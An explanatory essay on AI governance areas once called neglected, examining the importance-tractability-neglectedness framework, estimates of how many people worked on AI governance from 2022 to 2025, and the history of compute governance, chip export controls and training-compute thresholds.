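# AI governance areas once called neglected that later filled up

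## What it means to call an area neglected

AI governance covers the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape the effects of building and using artificial intelligence. Part of the field focuses on catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control, do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a large war. Around 2020 to 2022, people in that part of the field often called it neglected, meaning that it had few people and little money, and gave this as a reason to join. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review whose text mentions December 2021, put the number of researchers working on AI strategy or policy with a long-term view at "only a handful", compared with perhaps 20 to 50 working full time on technical safety.

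Advice of this kind takes years to act on. The review told newcomers to spend their first few years learning the issues, finding out how government works and meeting people, and to leave specific proposals for later. Someone who started at the end of 2021 would have been ready to push a proposal in 2024 or 2025. The review also warned that, until recently, a newcomer to research had needed to rank among roughly the top 30 people in the whole field. In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* said there had been "very few roles" when the organisation first recommended the path, but that this was no longer so. A year later, 74 people took part in the three-month fellowship of a single research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

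A claim that an area is empty can be true when written but false by the time a reader acts on it. This doesn't necessarily mean the reader made a mistake. In a 2024 update, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above technical safety research in its career ranking, partly because the number of roles had grown so much.

Compute governance is one of three areas that filled up in this way. It steers AI development through computing power, or compute, especially the specialised chips that developers use by the thousand to train large models and the data centres that hold them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is appealing because outsiders can detect a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, regulators can measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production.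 Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share than chips.

Another is the evaluation of frontier models, which means testing whether AI models at or near the most capable level of their time have dangerous abilities or behave in dangerous ways. Such tests already affect what companies do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

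The last of the three is the AI safety institute, a government body, whatever its current name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and its staff help run the secretariat of the report that Bengio chairs.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The preference for neglected areas comes from a framework that effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, use to choose among problems. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the framework quantitative in late 2014.

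The grantmaker's version has three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), tractability (whether extra funding can achieve real progress) and neglectedness (how little attention the problem gets from other donors, businesses and governments). Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the three as proxies for cost-effectiveness where a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. On this account, neglectedness matters only so far as it predicts what the next dollar will achieve.

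The grantmaker applied the criteria to AI early. Luke Muehlhauser, then a senior research analyst there, told Inside Philanthropy in 2019 (*Important But Neglected*) that the organisation had judged AI risk very important and mostly neglected by funders, but was much less sure that it was tractable. The grantmaker had just given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

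The quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where importance becomes "scale" and tractability becomes "solvability". Each factor is a ratio:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ one extra person (or dollar)

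Scale is the good done divided by the percentage of the problem solved. Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person. Multiplying the three cancels the shared percentages and gives the good done per extra person.

Suppose each percent of a problem solved is worth 10 units of good, and a 1 percent increase in staff solves another 0.1 percent of it. If 50 people work on the problem, one more is a 2 percent increase and adds 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people work on it, one more is a 0.2 percent increase and adds only 0.2 units. The problem is equally serious in both cases and responds equally well to a given percentage increase in staff, but one person is a smaller percentage of the larger staff.

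80,000 Hours scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with 10 full-time staff scores 10 for neglectedness, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more in total, and regards a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. An area that grows from 10 full-time staff to 1,000 loses four points, which can erase a lead that was once large enough to support a confident ranking.

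80,000 Hours acknowledges this weakness in its guidance. Some problems will attract far more effort in future than others, and it says it has no general way to allow for that, beyond avoiding extremely low neglectedness scores and trying to consider where resources are heading. It also warns that a problem's score depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health partly because it is a well-chosen part of it, and anyone with a motive could make an area look more neglected by defining it more narrowly.

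### Why small fields come out ahead

The arithmetic above held solvability fixed while the field grew tenfold. That assumption amounts to a claim about diminishing returns, and a short derivation makes it explicit. Let R be the resources in a field, counted in full-time people, and let the total value of the field's work grow with the logarithm of R:

V = k ln R

Here k is a constant that combines how much the problem matters and how well it responds to effort. The slope of this curve is k/R, so the marginal value of one more person joining is about k/R.

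The 11th person adds 10 percent to a field of 10, while the 501st adds 0.2 percent to a field of 500. If a field's value is k times the natural logarithm of its size, and k is the same for both fields, the 11th person contributes about k/10 and the 501st about k/500, a roughly fiftyfold difference (about 48 with exact logarithms). Each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69k, but doubling the small field takes 10 recruits and doubling the large one takes 500.

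Marginal value can be far lower than average value. On the same curve, the average value per person in a field of 500 is about 0.012k, roughly six times what the 501st person adds. An area can therefore have an impressive record even though one more person would add little.

Under this rule, a person who chooses a field of 10 people and enters it when it has 500 adds about a fiftieth of the marginal value they planned on, provided k has stayed the same. But k may have risen, because governments that once ignored a subject may start asking for advice on it, which makes everyone who can advise them more valuable.

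A single donor can also raise R quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of lead poisoning, which kills over 1.5 million people a year. Work on it received about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before the grantmaker launched a dedicated fund in 2024. The fund deployed $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate of spending. If the k/R rule holds there, the fund cut the value of the next donor's dollar to less than a third of what it had been.

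Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from the make-up of a typical field. He assumes that the field has many separate problems whose difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that a problem's difficulty is not strongly linked to the value of solving it, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 person-years on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Each batch takes ten times as much effort as the one before but yields the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with effort.

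The result does not depend much on how well people choose problems. If they know the costs and benefits and pick the best problems first, Cotton-Barratt finds roughly the same curve over a middle range. If they know nothing and work on everything in parallel, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems each 5 percent harder than the one before, the marginal return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the return after 200, where the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. His companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), cites supporting data from drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research. He notes that the approximation is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Areas that people call neglected are usually at the beginning.

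Even where the curve is right, an area may be empty for a good reason. 80,000 Hours accepts neglectedness as a guide only if others ignore the area for bad reasons. Research on the causes of ageing has few dedicated institutes partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard, and that belief, if correct, lowers k. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written for Open Philanthropy at the end of 2020, listed several reasons why few people in AI governance shared his concern with the most extreme effects of AI: such issues were speculative, lay beyond most actors' planning horizons, and might be intractable until later. Short planning horizons leave good opportunities for others and intractability does not, but an outsider counting the people in an area can't tell which is keeping the number small.

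### Three claims in one word

People who call an area neglected may mean that few people work on it, that few people work on it for the right reason, or that less gets done than the problem needs. These claims need different evidence.

To check whether few people do the work, one has to count everyone who does it, whatever their motive. It is hard to decide what qualifies. Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* includes any research that helps answer part of the field's questions, such as studies of present-day AI by people with no interest in extreme risk, and even histories of how governments handled other technologies. Under this rule, the field looks well populated.

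A count by motive includes only those who work on a problem because of catastrophic risk, and it gives much smaller numbers. The career review that found a handful of researchers used roughly this kind of count, since it mentioned in the same passage a significant amount of work on nearer-term questions such as the regulation of self-driving cars. Motive is an imperfect guide to usefulness, though. Muehlhauser thought relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus, but he listed a good deal of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome regardless of why it was done, including analyses of the semiconductor supply chain and of methods for checking that AI systems are reliable.

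Calling an area neglected can also mean that it gets less effort than the problem needs. Open Philanthropy used the word this way when it looked for parts of a cause with "little support relative to their importance". A field can be neglected in this sense even if many people work in it. Coefficient Giving reports that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Tuberculosis research may therefore be badly short of money, even though it is not a small field. Using this meaning in the three-factor product counts importance twice, because importance already has its own term.

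A hypothetical case shows how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose 200 people test whether AI models can help an attacker shut down power grids, and testing every new model properly takes 120 people. Of the 200, 190 work for grid operators and security firms that want to protect their customers, and 10 do it because they fear a catastrophe. If we count only people with that fear, the area looks almost deserted, but if we count everyone doing the work, it has more people than it needs. If the number of models then grows until proper testing takes 1,000 people, the area is 800 people short, even though both counts are unchanged.

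The value of k/R also depends on who is counted in R. The next person seems to add k/10 if R is 10, but only a twentieth as much, k/200, if R is 200. The right figure is 200 if the grid operators' staff run the same tests as the ten worried people, but closer to 10 if the staff test only for minor outages and not for failures that would black out a whole country.

80,000 Hours counts only "direct effort", the work of groups consciously focused on the problem, and then lowers solvability where others do much of the useful work by accident. Applied correctly, this method gives the same answer. Adding ten more worried people raises the total from 200 to 210, which on the logarithmic curve adds about 0.049k, or roughly k/200 for each recruit, as before. Combining the small headcount from one method with the high solvability from the other overstates the value of joining by a factor of twenty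 in this example.

Current claims of neglect still differ in kind. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* calls fieldbuilding, the work of training people and creating infrastructure for AI safety, "badly neglected" because many qualified people prefer direct work, which leaves promising posts hard to fill. This is a claim about need that vacancy records could test. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* describes careers in advocacy as often neglected. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists AI welfare, AI character, AI persuasion and the concentration of human power among neglected areas. Advertisers, campaign strategists and scholars of propaganda also work on persuasion, so the size of that field depends heavily on whether their work is counted.

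## How many people worked on AI governance, 2020 to 2026

Estimates of how many people work on AI governance rose from about 60 in January 2022 to about 500 in September 2025. Much of that rise is real growth, but some comes from longer lists of organisations and looser rules about who belongs in the field.

The low figure, around 60 people, is a guess from Clarke (2022) in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*. It counts only people who worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term impacts, whether they researched strategy, drafted and promoted policies, carried them out inside governments and companies, or trained newcomers. Clarke named organisations where such people worked but gave no figure for any of them, so readers could not check the total.

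Later that year, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) gave a figure for a much smaller group, people who use technical skills such as hardware engineering or information security to help rules on AI succeed. One expert involved in this work estimated that the equivalent of about 8 to 15 people working full time did it with a focus on especially large-scale risks. The estimate may leave out most of the people who were then testing models, because the post missed or underplayed model evaluations until it was updated.

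In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that about 100 full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers worked on non-technical AI safety, with a range of 41 to 203. This category is a little wider than AI governance, since it also covers forecasting and research on the field itself. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, conversations with employees, publications and LinkedIn. He estimated 76 FTE at 12 organisations, added 10 for everyone else, and rounded the total of 86 up to 100. He trusted this estimate less than his figure of about 300 for technical safety research, which he had studied more closely and found easier to define.

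A commenter thought about 55 was more accurate. The commenter wrote that two organizations on the draft list had no full-time non-technical researchers, and that others, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had only a few people focused on AI safety. McAleese removed those two and lowered several other figures, but he kept CSET at 10. The two strictest counts, the commenter's 55 and Clarke's 60, were close.

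### From 100 to 500 in three years

For a while, people projected the 2022 figures forward. In a 2024 forum thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese applied growth of 28 percent a year to his combined total of 400 people in technical and non-technical work and got about 580. He had derived that rate from technical researchers alone. The same calculation gives about 840 for September 2025.

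McAleese (2025) counted again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and estimated a total of about 1,100 FTE, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. His non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTE, though the text of one version gives 49 organisations and 500 FTE. He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications and made what he called an intuitive guess of each one's FTE.

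A rise from 100 people to 500 in three years is growth of 71 percent a year, but McAleese reports about 30 percent, which would have taken 100 people to only about 220 over the same period. The rates differ for two reasons, the first being that his list of organisations changed.

| Organisations in the 2025 table | Number | FTE in the 2022 count | FTE in the 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 2022 list | 12 | 76 | 166 |
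| Founded by 2022 but not on that list | 13 | not listed | 128 |
| Founded in 2023 or later | 20 | none | 195 |
| "Other" | not applicable | 10 | no such row |
| Total | 45 | 86 | 489 |

The 13 older organisations in the second row include The Future Society (founded in 2014), the AI Now Institute (2017) and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018). They had staff in 2022, but the first count left them out, except for any who were among the 10 "others". Their 128 FTE therefore look like new arrivals, although many were already there.

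The 12 organisations on both lists allow a rough correction to the 2022 total. They grew from 76 to 166 FTE, a factor of about 2.2. If the 13 missing organisations grew at the same pace, they had about 59 FTE in 2022, which raises that year's total to about 145. Growth from 145 to 489 is about 50 percent a year. If the missing organisations did not grow at all, the 2022 total was about 214 and growth was about 32 percent a year. The field probably more than tripled, but a fivefold rise is not well supported.

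The other reason is that McAleese's 2025 graphs give every organisation its present staff in every year since its founding. The Centre for the Governance of AI therefore has 40 FTE from 2018 onwards, although he had counted 10 there in 2022. Adding up the table this way gives 227 FTE for 2020 and 294 for 2022, about three times what he had estimated at the time. Growth from 294 in 2022 to 489 in 2025 is only 18 percent a year.

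His 30 percent appears to be an average over a much longer period. DeepMind, with 10 FTE, is the only organisation in the table that existed in 2010, and growth from 10 to 489 over 15 years is 30 percent a year. The straight line he fitted to the data adds the same number of people each year, so it has no constant percentage growth rate.

One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* concluded that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety, even in the previous three years. In the headline totals, however, technical safety doubled while governance grew fivefold. Another commenter, who had been around in 2015, said that at most 30 people did technical research on extreme AI risks then, compared with about 50 in the model. In response, McAleese accepted that the method inflates the early years. His 2022 model had partly avoided this by assuming that each organisation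 grew steadily from its founding.

McAleese's estimates for past years also keep going up. Another commenter noticed that his count of technical researchers in 2016 rose from under 50 in the first analysis to over 100 in the second. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working for years, the present count is probably too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese thought the change of model explained part of the revision. But the 2022 list also missed 13 governance organisations, which fits the commenter's pattern, and the 2025 list presumably has gaps too.

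The strongest evidence that people entered the field is the 195 FTE at organisations founded in 2023 or later, because a longer list of organisations can't explain them. They make up 40 percent of the total. Three government bodies account for 85 of the 195, and most of the rest are at small research and advocacy groups, such as Pause AI with 20 and SaferAI with 14. The 195 also include five at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was founded in 2000 but appears in the non-technical table as a 2024 entry.

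### Official staff numbers

Governments publish some figures of their own, which are mostly higher. McAleese gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) 50 FTE in his technical table and 25 in his non-technical one. DSIT (2026), the British department that runs AISI, reports in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. AISI's website doesn't list how many people work on its policy, operations and strategy teams.

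Hiring after September 2025 could explain some of the gap, but an undated opinion article in European Business Review suggests it doesn't explain all of it. The article put the institute at over 150 staff when the European AI Office had about 85. The AI Office had passed 100 by mid-2025, so the British institute had probably outgrown McAleese's figure of 75 before he made his estimate, although an opinion article is weak evidence for a headcount.

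McAleese gave a figure of 50 FTE for the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported that it had more than 100 experts a year after its June 2024 launch. The Commission later gave a figure of more than 125 staff, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported plans to recruit another 35. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

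Whether McAleese's figure of 50 was too low depends on which of the office's staff count as working on AI governance. The office has six units, and their subjects include robotics, health and AI for societal good. If all the staff count, McAleese missed at least half of them. If only the safety unit counts, his figure may have been slightly high, since Virkkunen gave "over 40" the following year.

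McAleese estimated that the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had 10 FTE staff. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. With 10 staff, $11.0 million would be $1.1 million per person, so either the centre has more staff than McAleese thought or much of its money goes on things like computing and contractors.

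### Counting by motive and by activity

Staff lists don't show why people took their jobs. A commenter on Clarke's overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, pointed out that very few people at CSET or The Future Society approached their work from a long-term perspective. More did at DeepMind and OpenAI, though not a majority. At some other places, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's AI team, most or all of the staff did.

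The two methods give different figures for CSET in the 2022 count. McAleese defended his figure of 10 by saying that CSET seemed to have a core group of about five researchers and 20 to 30 others, and that it had already published more than 20 papers that year, about half of them related to AI governance. The commenter who wanted a lower total replied that, according to a trustworthy account, well under 10 people there focused on AI safety. Both could be right, because the commenter was counting people with a particular focus while McAleese was trying to measure how much relevant research CSET produced. By 2025, McAleese's figure for CSET was 20.

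The estimate of 8 to 15 FTE comes with a similar qualification. In a footnote, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* says that significantly more people did most of these kinds of work because of other concerns, though their work might not be well aimed at large-scale risks. The footnote gives no number. Someone who read only the main text could easily have taken 8 to 15 as the number of engineers working on such problems worldwide.

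In 2022, McAleese first estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, had 10 non-technical safety staff. He cut this to 4 after criticism, then listed 25 in 2025. A researcher at the centre commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the 25 covered a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities work, and that perhaps a quarter of it concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. A quarter of 25 is about six people, which would eliminate most of the centre's apparent growth. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation and could lower this one.

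The same researcher expected a similar problem at other broad institutes such as Ada Lovelace. If a quarter of the 40 FTE at Leverhulme and Ada Lovelace qualify, and only 4 of the 38 at CSET and The Future Society do, the 2025 total falls from 489 to 425. Leaving out the 85 government posts, where nobody has asked about motives, brings it to 340. That is still nearly six times Clarke's 60, though many of the 340 may also have other concerns, and some worked at organisations Clarke may not have had in mind. The field grew by either method, but any estimate of the increase by motive is mostly guesswork.

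A count of everyone who does this work, wherever they are employed, should be well above 489. Another commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, told McAleese that he had really counted the people at AI safety organisations. Such a count misses researchers who do the same work under another name, such as those at Chinese research institutes or at American university centres for "responsible AI". It also includes some staff who do other work, but the commenter expected the missing people to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the field.

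In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) accepts this criticism and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, including both technical and governance work. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 and governance has the same share as in McAleese's totals, about 1,400 of them work on governance, nearly three times as many as McAleese estimated. 80,000 Hours doesn't break the number down, so this calculation is only an indication of how many people could work outside the organisations on McAleese's list.

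### Google Scholar profiles

Google Scholar profiles provide a check that does not depend on anyone's list of organisations. Researchers can add labels for their interests, and McAleese found about 45 profiles with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. That is more than a sixfold rise, or about 88 percent a year, faster than any of the growth rates above.

The label supports the view that the field grew a great deal, but it is a poor measure of how much. It takes a few seconds to add and doesn't show whether someone works on the subject full time or writes one paper a year. It has also become attractive to people who previously called the same work technology law or AI ethics. In 2022, only about 8 of the 45 people with the label worked outside the organisations on McAleese's list, so he had already counted most of them. If the label has since spread to legal scholars and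 political scientists around the world, part of the sixfold rise comes from people renaming work they already did.

### No reliable count for 2026

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026) reviewed about three years of material on hiring and found no reasonably reliable estimate of how many people work full time on AI safety. It listed such an estimate among the things somebody ought to publish. Information on governance was especially scarce, and the most thorough public account of what governance organisations wanted from new staff dated from 2023.

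The review identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, and offers a guess that the number who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. If that is right, these programmes produce about as many graduates every year as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Fewer people take up jobs in governance, because some complete more than one fellowship and others leave for different work. MATS, a large technical programme, reports that 80 percent of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* doubts that other programmes do better and gives several reasons they might do worse.

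### "Empty" and "crowded"

The counts for 2022 support the claim that few people worked on AI governance because of catastrophic or very long-term risk. Clarke's guess and the correction to McAleese's list were both near 60, and even a large error would leave the number in the low hundreds. The counts don't show that few people worked on AI governance overall, because nobody in these exchanges tried to count everyone. The author who came closest to describing the area as empty said in a footnote that others were active in it.

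The total is also little help in estimating the size of any one area. McAleese sorts his non-technical organisations under headings such as research, governance, advocacy and forecasting, none of which corresponds to compute governance or to the testing of frontier models. Clarke commented under the original post that an estimate of the effort going into each kind of work would have improved it, but that there had been no time to make one. Someone choosing where to work needs figures for each area, because a field can triple in size while one of its areas stays at three people.

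The starting figure for 2022 also affects estimates of how much a newcomer adds. If the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the size of the field, growth from 60 people in 2022 to 489 in 2025 means that a newcomer in 2025 adds about an eighth as much as one did in 2022. Using the corrected 2022 count of 145 raises that to nearly a third.

Whether the field is crowded is harder to establish, because that depends on how much work needs doing. Qureshi still calls AI risks severely neglected, and compares the few thousand people working on them with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison shows that AI risks as a whole get less effort than some other problems, but not that a particular part of AI governance is short of people or that the next applicant would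 be useful there.

Hiring records suggest that AI governance has many entry-level applicants but too few experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that most governance fellowships received plenty of applications, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. It also cites unpublished data pointing to a high need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and the policy. Headcounts don't show these differences in experience and skill, because they count a new graduate and a former ministerial adviser as one FTE each.

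## Compute governance

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI hardware* estimated that in mid-2023 roughly 10 to 20 people worked full time on compute governance because they feared that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently wreck its future. It also estimated that 3 to 12 people with the same motive forecast AI progress from hardware trends. The method was to ask around, tally the people who came to mind and raise the upper bound to allow for gaps. The count leaves out the officials, trade lawyers and chip company staff who had been dealing with American chip restrictions since October 2022, most of them presumably for other reasons.

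### Why chips are easier to control than code

Models and data are files that anyone can copy, but a developer who needs 5,000 more chips has to buy or rent them from one of the few companies that can supply them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described the supply chain in the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC, which Heim thought had about 90 percent of the market for cutting-edge chips, prints the designs onto silicon, and TSMC or another company packages the chips. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan agree on a rule, they can cut a buyer off from most of the world's best chips.

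Heim thought some of these advantages would last longer than others. Chips will always be physical and countable, but the industry could become less concentrated. He doubted that this would happen soon, because cutting-edge chips are so hard to make.

The restrictions can also be narrow. Heim estimated that specialised AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all chips, and that fewer than 10 data centres could train the largest models of 2023. Developers have to put thousands of chips in the same building so that the chips can exchange data quickly, which makes a large training run hard to hide. A cloud company also knows how many chips each customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. It doesn't know whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones, but it can work out from the bill the largest model the customer could have trained.

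Compute governance helps only while dangerous models need a lot of chips. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and Wiblin worried that a home computer might be enough within a decade or two. Heim replied that the approach gains time. Sastry and colleagues list the same weakness and add that small specialised models may be dangerous too, and that restrictions give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own.

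### The first reports

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, in 2018, with being among the first to point out how much compute matters for governing AI. More detailed work came from CSET, the Georgetown policy centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up. In a 2020 report that 80,000 Hours quotes, CSET's Saif Khan calculated what developers lose without specialised chips. An AI chip a thousand times as efficient as an ordinary processor is worth 26 years of normal progress in ordinary processors. Older AI chips, whose transistors are larger and use more power, cost developers at least ten times as much overall as the best ones. In 2021 CSET studied which countries dominate each step of chip production. Officials who wanted to hold back China's military could use these findings as easily as researchers worried about catastrophe.

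Heim's first contribution was a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). He wrote it in about 300 hours during a Stanford programme on existential risks, with a CSET researcher as one of his mentors. He had trained as an electrical engineer and was testing whether the subject suited him. The series presented compute governance as a branch of AI governance and gave three reasons why it might work: data centres take up a lot of space, they use a lot of energy and water, and few companies make the chips. The people he consulted in AI governance mostly agreed that less cautious developers should get less compute, but not on which policies would achieve this.

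In the series, Heim also called the study of trends in compute a "fairly small" field. It covers how much compute developers use, what they spend, and how quickly algorithms become more efficient, so his remark is weak evidence about how many people worked on governing chips. He relied on a handful of papers and blamed the shortage partly on missing data, since developers rarely published what their models had cost to train. In a footnote, he thought it somewhat likely that within the next few decades governments would tighten controls on AI hardware exports, and might even classify the hardware as weapons. Export controls did tighten about a year later.

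### Export controls, 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of technology with military uses, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Heim told Wiblin that the government restricted both at once because a ban on chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own.

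BIS defined restricted chips by both their computing speed and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second for data exchange. Officials wanted to restrict supercomputers but not consumer goods, and a limit on computing speed alone would have covered gaming cards and, after a few more years of progress, laptops. The definition covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100.

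Nvidia responded with chips for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, at about 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that the slower connection raised the cost of training a frontier model by 10 to 30 percent, an increase that a developer who thought AI important would pay. He wanted the increase to be tenfold or more.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and defined restricted chips by their computing performance, which covered Nvidia's modified versions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that BIS also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities developing advanced chips. From 17 November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere.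 BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The most ambitious expansion was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. It also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but exempted weights that developers had published (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

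On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Chip companies and several allied governments had protested against the rule. But BIS did not formally remove it for another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which parts still applied. The guidance of May 2026 was meant to settle one of these questions.

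BIS then relaxed the controls on China itself. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse any licence to sell China an Nvidia H200 or an equivalent chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this default with case-by-case review. The H200 is more powerful than either of the chips the original rule was written to stop.

### Thresholds for training runs

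Export controls restrict who gets chips, while other proposals would let governments see what developers do with them. Britain had an early chance to adopt one of these. In March 2023 an expert panel published the *Future of Compute Review* for the British government and recommended a national computing resource for AI researchers. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues welcomed that idea, which several of them had supported in evidence to the panel. They objected that the long report gave the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and made no recommendations about them.

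The five signatories, including Heim, wanted the government to explore four measures. Researchers who used large amounts of the national resource would have to show that they used it responsibly. Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. Compute providers would check the identity of their largest customers, as banks do. Academics would get access to large models that companies had already trained.

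The United States adopted a version of the second idea in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and to share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

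The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

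A regulator can relate such thresholds to numbers of chips with a simple product:

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of time in use

Heim gave 5,000 chips running for six months as an example of a run that governments might want to know about. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and is busy 40 percent of the time. Six months is about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, so the run comes to roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about three times the European threshold but less than a third of the American one. A six-month run would need about 1,600 of these chips to reach the European threshold and about 16,000 to reach the American one.

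The executive order had been in force for less than 15 months when President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The European threshold survived, probably in part because it is set in legislation, which a new leader can't cancel alone.

### Nineteen authors and a few million dollars

The fullest statement of the field's ideas is a February 2024 paper by Sastry and 18 co-authors. The group had 15 affiliations between them, with five people at OpenAI and four at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper sorts a dozen possible measures by three purposes. A government could use compute to see what developers are doing (for example, with an international registry of AI chips), to decide who can build what (by giving beneficial projects more compute), or to enforce rules (by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run). The authors disagreed about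 which measures were desirable, and noted that governments were already piloting some while others still needed basic research.

The 19 listed authors can't be compared directly with the 10 to 20 people working full time in the field in mid-2023, because they include an economist, a law professor and the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, none of whom worked full time on compute. Four of the five people who had criticised the British review are also on the list, which suggests that the core of the field was still small.

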